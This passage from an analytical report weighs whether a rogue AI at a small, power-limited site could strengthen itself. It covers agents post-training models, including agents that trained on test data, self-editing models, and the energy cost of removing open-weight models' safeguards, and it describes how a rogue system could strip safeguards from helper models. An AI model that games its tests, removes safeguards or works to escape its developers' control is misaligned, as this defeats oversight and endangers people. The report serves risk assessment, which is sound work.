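The cheating also casts some doubt on the function-calling record. The public copy of that test keeps its questions in a file labelled as training data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which set the 89 per cent record, repeatedly trained on that file in other runs. The inspection should have caught any such training in the record run, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss cases. Training on its own tests would not help a system become more able, because its score would rise without the ability the test is meant to measure. An unsupervised system would need to avoid this mistake over many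 rounds of training.

### Newer agents and more structured work

Scores on *PostTrainBench* have risen quickly. In the version at the ICML conference in 2026, the best agent scored 27.9 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 36.2 per cent on the same seven tests. Part of the improvement comes from organising the agent's work better.

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents written procedures and tools for planning, preparing data, training, testing and keeping a log. The agent had to check that its data matched the format of the test, try a small run before a large one, and record what it had learned from each attempt. The score rose from 12.1 to 19.6 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, and from 23.2 to 26.9 per cent with GPT-5.4. The gain for GPT-5.4 is less certain, because the same agent had scored 20.2 per cent in Rank and colleagues' tests. Its results therefore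 vary between experiments by nearly as much as the new tools added.

In trials on Qwen3-4B, removing the agent's planning and logging tools lowered the score from 32.6 to 24.1 per cent. Failed attempts to run the test rose from 7.6 to 19.6 per cent of all such attempts, because the agent lost track of which model to test and which earlier fixes it could reuse.

*TrainExplorer* (2026), from researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese universities, addresses two other weaknesses. Agents tend to stay with the first strategy they try, and they change several things at once, so they can't tell which change helped. The system uses a library of findings from more than 300 papers to draw up a list of candidate strategies. One agent then proposes a single change, another carries it out, and a third compares the result with the previous version. All three agents run on GLM-5.2, the open-weight model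 with 744 billion weights.

TrainExplorer scored 39.0 per cent, while GLM-5.2 in Claude Code, an ordinary scaffold, scored 31.7. TrainExplorer switched its data source or training objective in 37.5 per cent of consecutive runs, compared with 9.5 per cent for Claude Code. Tests on Qwen3-1.7B support both parts of the design. The score fell from 37.8 to 32.5 per cent without the strategy list and to 34.2 without the single changes. But TrainExplorer chooses its final model by its score on the test itself. The researchers repeated the evaluation three times, which removes some of the luck but not the advantage of picking a version that suits those particular questions.

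The latest results need a different baseline. Version 1.2 of PostTrainBench, dated 30 September 2026, leaves out function calling and scores HumanEval differently. On its leaderboard Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 43.8 per cent, and GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model, has 36.8. Taking function calling out of the original figure for the makers' tuned versions gives

(51.1 − 0.0746 × 85.0) / (1 − 0.0746) = 48.4 per cent.

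The table applies the same correction to other results. The comparison with version 1.2 is approximate because the older results still use the old HumanEval scoring.

| Agent or baseline | All seven tests | Without function calling |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Untrained models with examples in the prompt | 18.1% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first version of the paper | 23.2% | 18.9% |
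| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.2% | 31.5% |
| Kimi K3 in Claude Code | 32.0% | 33.8% |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | 39.0% | 34.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, version 1.2 | | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, version 1.2 | | 43.8% |
| Makers' tuned versions | 51.1% | 48.4% |

Without function calling, the best agent in the first paper did slightly worse than a prompt with examples. Opus 5.5 has closed almost 90% of the gap between the untrained models and the makers' versions, so newer agents do much more than correct the format of answers. The agents still have an easier job than the makers, because an agent's score on version 1.2 comes from 24 separately trained models, each adapted to one test, while the makers' score comes from four models that have to handle everything.

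More time helps only if an agent uses it well. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours. Rank and colleagues tried a 20-hour limit but abandoned the experiment because agents often stopped before the tenth hour. TrainExplorer used its time better. Between the fifth and tenth hours, its best score so far on a competition maths test rose from 13.3 to 33.3 per cent, or from 4 problems to 10, though the test is small enough for luck to matter.

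### The electricity used by the agent

An H100 draws at most 700 watts, so ten hours of training uses at most

0.7 kW × 10 hours = 7 kilowatt-hours.

Adding the chip's share of the energy used by the rest of its server brings this to about 12.5 kilowatt-hours. These figures leave out the energy used to run the agent's own model. In most of the experiments, that model ran elsewhere, often in a large data centre, and the scaffold sent it text over the internet. A rogue system without access to such a service would have to run itself on its own hardware.

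GLM-5.2 shows roughly what that would take. Its weights take up about 440 gigabytes in 4-bit form, so they fit on a server with eight H100s and leave 200 gigabytes for the text it is processing. Such a server draws about 10 kilowatts, so running it at full load for ten hours would use 100 kilowatt-hours, 14 times as much as the H100 that does the training.

The real figure would probably be lower, because the agent waits while its training jobs run. Rank and colleagues counted an average of 29 million tokens per run for GPT-5.3 Codex at its high reasoning setting. If GLM-5.2 processed that many, it would need about

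2 × 40 × 10^9 × 29 × 10^6 = 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP.

Eight H100s running at 5 per cent of their peak would finish this in 1.6 hours and use about 16 kilowatt-hours. This estimate ignores the extra computation needed for attention over long texts, and assumes that the server does other work or switches to a low-power state for the rest of the time. Idle chips still use electricity, so an agent with a server to itself would use between 16 and 100 kilowatt-hours.

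A single DGX B300 has enough memory to run the agent and train the small model at the same time, even if the agent is as large as Kimi K3. The machine draws at most 14.5 kilowatts, so the ten-hour experiment would use at most 145 kilowatt-hours and stay within the small power budget. Compressing the agent to 4 bits might make it somewhat less capable than the versions whose scores are given above.

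A much smaller agent would use less power but might not work. Yu and colleagues tried models such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights, and found that they performed poorly as trainers. The experiments also relied on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to grade the writing and medical tests, and on public internet collections for most of the training data. An isolated system would need to replace both.

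### A model that writes its own training data

In PostTrainBench, one model trains another. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL in which a model updates its own weights. The model produces what they call a self-edit, which is a set of training examples and sometimes the settings for training on them. Their main experiment taught Qwen2.5-7B the contents of short passages through this cycle:

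1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it.
2. The software trains a LoRA adapter on those statements.
3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The software keeps the list that led to the best answers and trains the model to write more lists like it.

The last step is a simple form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for writing notes it learns more from. Zweiger and colleagues first tried GRPO, but training was unstable, so they switched to supervised fine-tuning on the successful notes. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly after training on one passage at a time or on 200 together.

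| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passages alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passages and the model's own statements, before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passages and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passages and the model's own statements, after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After two rounds of this training, the model's own statements helped it slightly more than those written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. With 200 passages, however, most of the gain came from writing statements at all, and learning to write better ones added only 2.8 points.

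In a second experiment, a Llama model with one billion weights trained itself on visual puzzles, choosing which rotated or resized copies of the examples to use and how fast to learn. Training it to choose these settings raised the success rate from 20 to 72.5 per cent. The final test had only eight puzzles, and Zweiger and colleagues had picked ones that the model could solve with the right settings. With settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight.

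The electricity needs are small. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the software trains an adapter and then questions the adapted model. Each round used 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage and three repetitions, for a total of 750 small training runs. A round took about six hours on two H100s and used roughly 8.4 kilowatt-hours. However, the method uses a lot of compute for what it teaches. SEAL needs a whole training run for each reward, while ordinary reinforcement learning on maths only has to compare an answer with the correct one.

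The model trained with SEAL also gradually lost accuracy on earlier passages as it learned new ones, though its accuracy did not collapse. Zweiger and colleagues did not add any protection against this, such as a penalty for getting worse at old material.

People still supplied much of what the system needed. The questions and correct answers came from an existing dataset, and GPT-4.1 graded the model's answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context, but they did not test this. The model's choices were also narrow. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up using Qwen3-8B, defines a self-edit more broadly as any procedure a system can run to improve its future version, including changes to its own software. Its experiments, like SEAL's, cover only edits that produce training data and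 settings.

### Training a copy and repeating the process

Agents can improve a small model on a chosen test without human help during the run. Training a copy of the agent is a different problem, though the amount of arithmetic is not the main obstacle. GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion weights per token, ten times as many as the largest models in PostTrainBench, so an equivalent experiment on it would take about 100 H100-hours. A DGX B300 could do that much arithmetic in less than six hours if the software ran equally well. Patronus AI has trained an adapter for GLM-5.2 on similar hardware, but its engineers had to solve several memory and software problems.

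The agent would have less to teach a copy of itself. A strong agent can write good examples for a weak model, as Opus 4.5 did when it made up medical questions and answers for Gemma-3-4B, but it has no such advantage over its equal. The copy has also been through post-training, so it has already made the easy gains in following instructions and formatting answers. To improve it further, the agent would need new information or automatically scored tasks that the copy sometimes fails. SEAL shows that a model can gain from new text without a stronger teacher, but it used models of at most seven billion weights and a training loop that people had designed, and the gains were in recalling facts and solving one kind of puzzle. *TrainExplorer* lists larger models and general-purpose post-training among the questions it leaves open.

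A system that keeps improving itself would also need each round to make the next one more productive, or at least no less so. Suppose the first round gains g points and every later round gains r times as much as the one before. If r is less than 1, the total approaches

g / (1 − r),

so a first gain of 10 points with r = 0.5 leads to no more than 20 points, however many rounds follow. Only if r is 1 or more does improvement continue without a limit. In SEAL, the gains shrank after the second round, probably because the model had settled on a style of note that worked well and had little more to learn about writing notes.

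PostTrainBench can't measure this effect, because the trained model never takes over the agent's job. A model with four billion weights that has learned to call functions would be a poor machine-learning engineer, and the next run starts with the same agent as before. Scores have risen because companies have built new agents, using far more computing power than one H100. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report for Epoch AI, Owen (2026) considers more broadly whether AI can take over AI research, and concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Neither PostTrainBench nor SEAL has shown a strong agent training a copy of itself that then does the next round of training better.

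## What does it take to remove a model's safeguards, and what is gained?

Few fine-tuning changes take less compute than removing a model's refusals. For a small model, it takes minutes and leaves most of its abilities intact. Giving a model hazardous skills or knowledge that it lacks takes longer and often fails.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

Safety training mainly teaches a model when to decline and leaves most of its pretraining knowledge in place. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues that an ability is extremely hard to remove once the pretrained model has it. Undoing safety training therefore means changing one general habit, how the model decides whether to answer.

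Changing a model's habit of refusing harmful requests involves little information, so even a small adapter can store the change. An operator can also weaken the habit by accident. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench* that fine-tuning on harmless material made models more likely to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability.

The best-known cost figure is now history. In 2023, researchers used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a model with 70 billion weights, for less than $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Even at $1 per GPU-hour, that would buy no more than 200 hours on one accelerator, or about 250 kilowatt-hours including its share of the server. A newer figure comes from *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026), whose researchers needed a deliberately unsafe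 model for comparison. Training one from Qwen2.5-7B took 62 seconds on four H200s, which draw about as much power as H100s. The energy comes to

4 × 1.25 kW × 62/3,600 hours = 0.09 kilowatt-hours,

roughly enough to boil a litre of water.

Published figures are lacking for the largest open-weight models of 2026, but arithmetic suggests that removing their safeguards would also take little energy. Training an adapter for GLM-5.2 on the same amount of text would take about four times as many operations as that run. Even with software a tenth as efficient, the training would use only 3 or 4 kilowatt-hours. The main requirement would be a server with enough memory to hold the model. This estimate assumes that a larger model needs no more training text than a small one to lose its refusals, which nobody has shown at that size.

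### Willingness and skill

Hossain and colleagues tested attacks on the safeguards of 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general-knowledge test. Under the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74, and models of seven or eight billion weights without special defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. In early tests on larger models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion-weight version.

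These scores mostly measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so they are weak evidence about whether its answers would help anyone cause harm. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the general-knowledge condition, the attack that produced the highest harmfulness score for Qwen3-8B cut the model's general-knowledge score from 59 to 18 per cent, leaving a model that would comply readily but be of little use.

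The effect of removing safeguards depends on what the model could already do. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares the dangerous abilities of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with and without safeguards, and reports that the difference grows with model size. The larger models already had more dangerous abilities, so removing their safeguards exposed more without having to teach them anything.

The newest open-weight models are more capable still. The British and American government institutes that test AI models jointly evaluated Kimi K3's cybersecurity capabilities around its release in July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes judged that it could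 attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had directed it to and given it initial access to the network.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025, OpenAI tested how far deliberate fine-tuning could raise a model's hazardous abilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, first to stop it refusing and then to make it as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a GPU budget of millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

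The first step worked easily. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and scores on general tests such as GPQA held up.

The second step improved the model's performance in biology, but unevenly. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the end of refusals and the use of a web browser. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

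The original model never refused the cybersecurity test problems, so there were no refusals to remove. Further training raised its score on professional hacking contests by less than the margin of error. Without hints, every version failed on all the simulated networks. Most failures were general, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon, and training on hacking problems did not fix them.

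Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3. It matched or slightly beat the three open-weight models. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level, at which a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers also judged the fine-tuned model to be below "High", and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

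The study probably understates what fine-tuning could achieve. The training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and nobody tried restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. The rival open-weight models weren't fine-tuned in this way, so their worst cases are unknown. The findings also apply only to gpt-oss, which newer models have overtaken. The difference in difficulty between removing refusals and adding skill is more likely to last, because even OpenAI's specialists found removing refusals much easier.

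Adding skill can also use far more electricity. At $3 per GPU-hour, a million dollars buys about 333,000 GPU-hours, which would use roughly 417,000 kilowatt-hours. A 20-kilowatt supply would take 2.4 years to deliver that, and a one-megawatt site about 17 days. The million dollars is the imagined attacker's budget, and the experiments may have cost much less.

Wallace and colleagues did not test self-improvement, the third kind of risk that OpenAI tracks. They thought more fine-tuning was unlikely to substantially increase the abilities that self-improvement requires.

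### Training models to resist tampering

The developer of a closed model can add filters and monitoring to it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without those protections, so a lasting defence has to be in the weights. One approach is to train the model so that later fine-tuning has less effect, for example by simulating attacks during safety training.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that inventors of these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but independent testers usually break them within several hundred training steps.

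Hossain and colleagues tested five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and themselves applied seven defences to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. A released model defended with the TAR method had a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its general-knowledge score before any attack was about 18 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended model. Some defences worked against a deliberately weak attack. The best result cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but under a full-strength attack the scores stayed at 0.82 or higher. Such defences might protect against careless fine-tuning but would not stop a determined operator.

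### Leaving hazardous knowledge out

Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents, while another used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used in training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

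The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text removed from their training data. The best post-training defences had resisted less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid a post-training defence.

Restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing refusals. A model that learns to answer one kind of forbidden question tends to answer others, since the same habit underlies all of its refusals. But learning one fact about a virus does not teach it the next. The operator has to find text that contains each fact and train on enough of it for the model to remember, a task closer to pretraining than to elicitation.

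Rathi and Radford measured this difference with medicine as a harmless stand-in, using models of up to 1.8 billion weights. They removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Restoring its performance took 13 times as many tokens as reversing unlearning, a post-training method that tries to erase knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further: during pretraining, they repeatedly trained a model to do worse on medical text. For a model of one billion weights, undoing this took more than 20 times as many tokens as undoing filtering alone.

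The compute barrier is still low in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, or roughly 43 kilowatt-hours, and they acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred training steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be scarcer than compute. A set of harmless research data and tests on hazardous subjects cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

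It is also uncertain how much of the resistance comes from missing knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports an experiment on the models from *Deep Ignorance*. Researchers rewrote some of the unfiltered model's attention weights without changing its outputs, and it then took longer to regain the hazardous knowledge through fine-tuning than the strictly filtered model did. The speed of relearning depends partly on how a model's weights are arranged, so slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge is absent.

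Filtering has limits too. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about the missing subjects when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A further defence blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents. Filtering also seems unsuited to preventing general tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to comply, because these do not depend on precise facts. The results are less encouraging at larger scale, where OpenAI roughly halved several sources of biology data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that reduction.

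### What a rogue system would gain

A rogue system already acts against its developers' wishes, so its own refusals are probably not its main obstacle. If it runs a copy of its weights on other hardware, it also avoids the filters and monitoring around the original. Some refusals might remain and interfere with particular tasks. Removing them would let the system attempt those tasks but would not improve its ability to do them.

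A rogue AI might gain more by removing other models' safeguards. It could use an open-weight model as a helper because that model needs less compute or is better at a certain kind of work. The helper might refuse harmful instructions, but would be more likely to comply without its safeguards. If the helper lacked some facts because its developer had filtered its training data, a rogue AI with internet access could often supply them in the prompt.

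The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. AI agents that can already fine-tune small models by themselves may well have the skill. A rogue system might not need to do any training, because people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards, as Casper and colleagues report.

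A megawatt limit does not constrain work this small. Including their share of the server's power, the four accelerators in the 62-second run would draw about 5 kilowatts, and the two that O'Brien and colleagues used for 17 hours would draw about 2.5 kilowatts.

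## Which steps towards a stronger model need a large site?

Adapter training and the removal of refusals fit on one or two servers. Pretraining a new model, reinforcement learning at the scale leading companies use, and research into better training methods all take far more computation. A small site can do this work only by running for longer, sometimes for centuries.

### Pretraining

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP of training, which makes that figure a convenient test case. At about 2.74 × 10^20 FLOP per day, a 10-kilowatt server with eight H100s would need

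10^26 / (2.74 × 10^20) ≈ 365,000 days,

or 1,000 years. The table repeats the sum for larger sites and for Rubin accelerators, using ordinary 16-bit arithmetic.

| Power for the servers | H100 servers | Rubin servers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kW | 1,000 years | 590 years |
| 20 kW, the small budget | 500 years | 300 years |
| 1 MW | 10 years | 6 years |
| 100 MW | 37 days | 22 days |
| 1,037 MW, as at New Carlisle | 3.5 days | 2 days |

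These times again assume 40 per cent of peak, and they leave out power for cooling and the network between servers. Even a one-megawatt site would take years, and finishing within twelve months would need about six megawatts of Rubin servers.

Memory is a second obstacle. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, 10^26 FLOP would train a dense model of about 1.1 trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens. The weights, gradients and optimiser state would fill nearly 18 terabytes of memory. Holding them would take at least eight DGX B300 servers, which together draw 116 kilowatts. Rubin servers drawing 20 kilowatts could do about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, roughly what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3 in 2020.

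Training a leading model does not always take 10^26 FLOP. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less, including some that advanced the frontier. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

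The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. An outside estimate, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a leading 2026 model, probably Mythos 5. If the true figure for some capable models is as low as 10^25 FLOP, a one-megawatt site with Rubin servers could repeat such a training run in about seven months, but a 20-kilowatt site would take 30 years.

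Lower precision would also shorten training. Nesov estimates that Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. A run of 10^26 FLOP done entirely in 8 bits would take about 16 months at one megawatt and 68 years at 20 kilowatts. Under any of these assumptions, a 20-kilowatt site is far too small for such a run, while a one-megawatt site is near the limit of what is feasible.

### Large-scale reinforcement learning

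A developer can make a model much more capable without pretraining it again. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's essay, reports almost identical pretraining losses (the error in predicting text before reinforcement learning) for three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Yet their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also had nearly equal losses, and their scores rose from 127 to 142.5 and then 149.

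Gains on such an index are gains in general ability, which short adapter runs have not clearly produced. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index's growth rate nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that these changes caused the faster growth, since companies also changed their data and other parts of post-training.

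The amount of computing behind these gains is mostly secret, but figures for some runs are public. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA GB200s to study how reinforcement learning improves with scale. It also includes figures for other projects. The table compares these runs with the 12-hour LoRA run on Kimi K3, assuming 1.8 kilowatts for a GB200 and 1.25 for an H100-class chip, including each chip's share of the server's or rack's power.

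| Run | GPU-hours | Energy | Time at 20 kW | Time at 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, LoRA | 768 | 1,500 kWh | 3 days | 1.5 hours |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion weights | 16,000 | 20,000 kWh | 6 weeks | 20 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 671 billion weights | 100,000 | 125,000 kWh | 9 months | 5 days |
| Khatri and colleagues' longest run, 8 billion weights | 100,000 | 180,000 kWh | 1 year | 8 days |
| Khatri and colleagues' whole study | 400,000 | 720,000 kWh | 4 years | 1 month |

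ProRL took 2,000 times as many GPU-hours as Tina, which started from the same model. LoRA would not shorten the larger runs much, because it does not speed up rollouts.

An operator with 20 kilowatts could supply the energy for any single run in the table within about a year, if the model fitted in memory. Current frontier runs are probably much larger. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only 3.75 per cent as much compute as its pretraining, but even that share of a 10^26 FLOP pretraining run would take 19 years on 20 kilowatts of H100 servers, or four and a half months on one megawatt. Both times assume that the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak, which rollouts rarely reach, so a real run would probably take longer.

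Khatri and colleagues found that accuracy on new problems of the same kind follows an S-shaped curve:

gain = maximum gain / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. With B at about 2, as in one of the paper's fits, a run that stops at a tenth of C_mid gets about 1 per cent of the possible gain, while one that reaches three times C_mid gets 90 per cent. The curve was fitted only to results after the first 1,500 GPU-hours, so it does not rule out quick early gains like Tina's, but it suggests that stopping early can forfeit most of the gain from a long run.

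Performance depends on the training method and the base model as well as on compute. Doing the final layer's arithmetic in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the estimated performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger mixture-of-experts model exceeded the eight-billion-weight model's performance with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute. A rogue system with a copy of strong weights and a good training method would therefore gain more performance from each GPU-hour than these small research models did.

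### Research and its experiments

Better recipes like this come mostly from trial and error. Theory rarely predicts whether a change to a model or its training will help, so researchers train one version with the change and one without. They repeat the comparison at other sizes, and in combination with other changes because improvements can overlap or cancel out. Khatri and colleagues compared loss functions, batch sizes, number formats and ways of choosing problems in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours each. They combined the best choices, then removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

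Their longest run used at most a quarter of the project's total compute. This helps explain why Kaplan reports modest training runs but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. 机器之心 lists experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning among the uses of compute. An experiment that takes 4,000 GPU-hours on GB200s uses about 7,200 kilowatt-hours, so a 20-kilowatt site could run 24 such experiments a year and a one-megawatt site about 1,200.

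A very capable AI doing research might choose its experiments better and need fewer of them. How far that helps depends on whether good ideas can substitute for computing power, a question that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats as central. In the paper's model, better AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI. If the work needs intelligence and experiments in roughly fixed proportions, adding intelligence alone soon stops helping, and this loop slows down.

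They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in inputs such as compute if each one-point rise on the capabilities index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for recent years is 9 per cent and rising, but that is for an industry with enormous amounts of compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as reported by AP (2026), found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the company also had its data centres to test ideas on. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

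A small site is a handicap partly because small experiments sometimes give different answers from large ones. Khatri and colleagues found that small batches and short reasoning limits looked better early in a run and worse later. A more serious mistake concerned the balance between model size and training data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) recounts how a 2020 study, also led by Kaplan, recommended spending extra compute mostly on larger models. The study had relied partly on models too small to show the right balance. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow together, a correction known as Chinchilla scaling. The two rules give nearly the same result at small scale, so small experiments could not easily have exposed the error.

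There is also good evidence that small experiments can be informative. Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of their 100,000-hour run from the first half, and did the same for shorter runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM by training each at several sizes, up to at most 29 million weights, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with size. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured six years of progress with runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, each of which an eight-H100 server completes in less than an hour.

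These results support using small experiments to measure a known improvement, particularly when researchers compare trends across several sizes. They are weaker evidence that a small site could discover new improvements. Khatri and colleagues predicted results at only twice the scale of their data, while a 20-kilowatt laboratory would have to predict results at hundreds of times the scale of its largest run. All three groups also tested ideas that other people had already found, often with more compute.

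### How fast efficiency improves

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, so the pretraining times above will fall. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains in capability to algorithmic progress. He also predicts that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, 机器之心 reports. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow.

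Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the speed of this progress. Since few models have all taken the same tests, they first placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting

score = σ(α(C − D))

to 1,324 results. C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. With a common scale, they could estimate how quickly the compute needed for a fixed ability falls, and found a reduction of about sixfold a year.

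At that rate, three years of progress would cut the 1,000-year run on one H100 server to

1,000 / 6³ ≈ 4.6 years.

If the rate applied to small sites, pretraining at today's 10^26 FLOP level would be within reach of a small site by the end of 2029. It would take about 17 months on 20 kilowatts of Rubin servers.

Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it does. Earlier work led by Ho estimated a total efficiency gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain by removing innovations from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. They could account for less than tenfold, or less than a hundredfold after adding estimates from other research.

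They attribute most of the missing gain to innovations that become more valuable with scale. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending that trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives Transformers a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling contributes a further factor of 3.7 and the remaining innovations a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. A developer with little compute would have gained far less from the same discoveries.

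The next table applies several measured rates to the same 1,000-year run. It assumes that each rate stays constant for three years and holds at the scale of the run.

| Estimate | Gain per year | The 1,000-year run after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, many benchmarks | 6 | 5 years |
| Earlier work led by Ho, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 44 years |
| Cunningham and colleagues, training time to match GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5 | 60 years |
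| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 budgets | 2.1 | 110 years |
| Patel and Han, at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 150 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models, 2012–2023 | At most 1.5 | At least 280 years |

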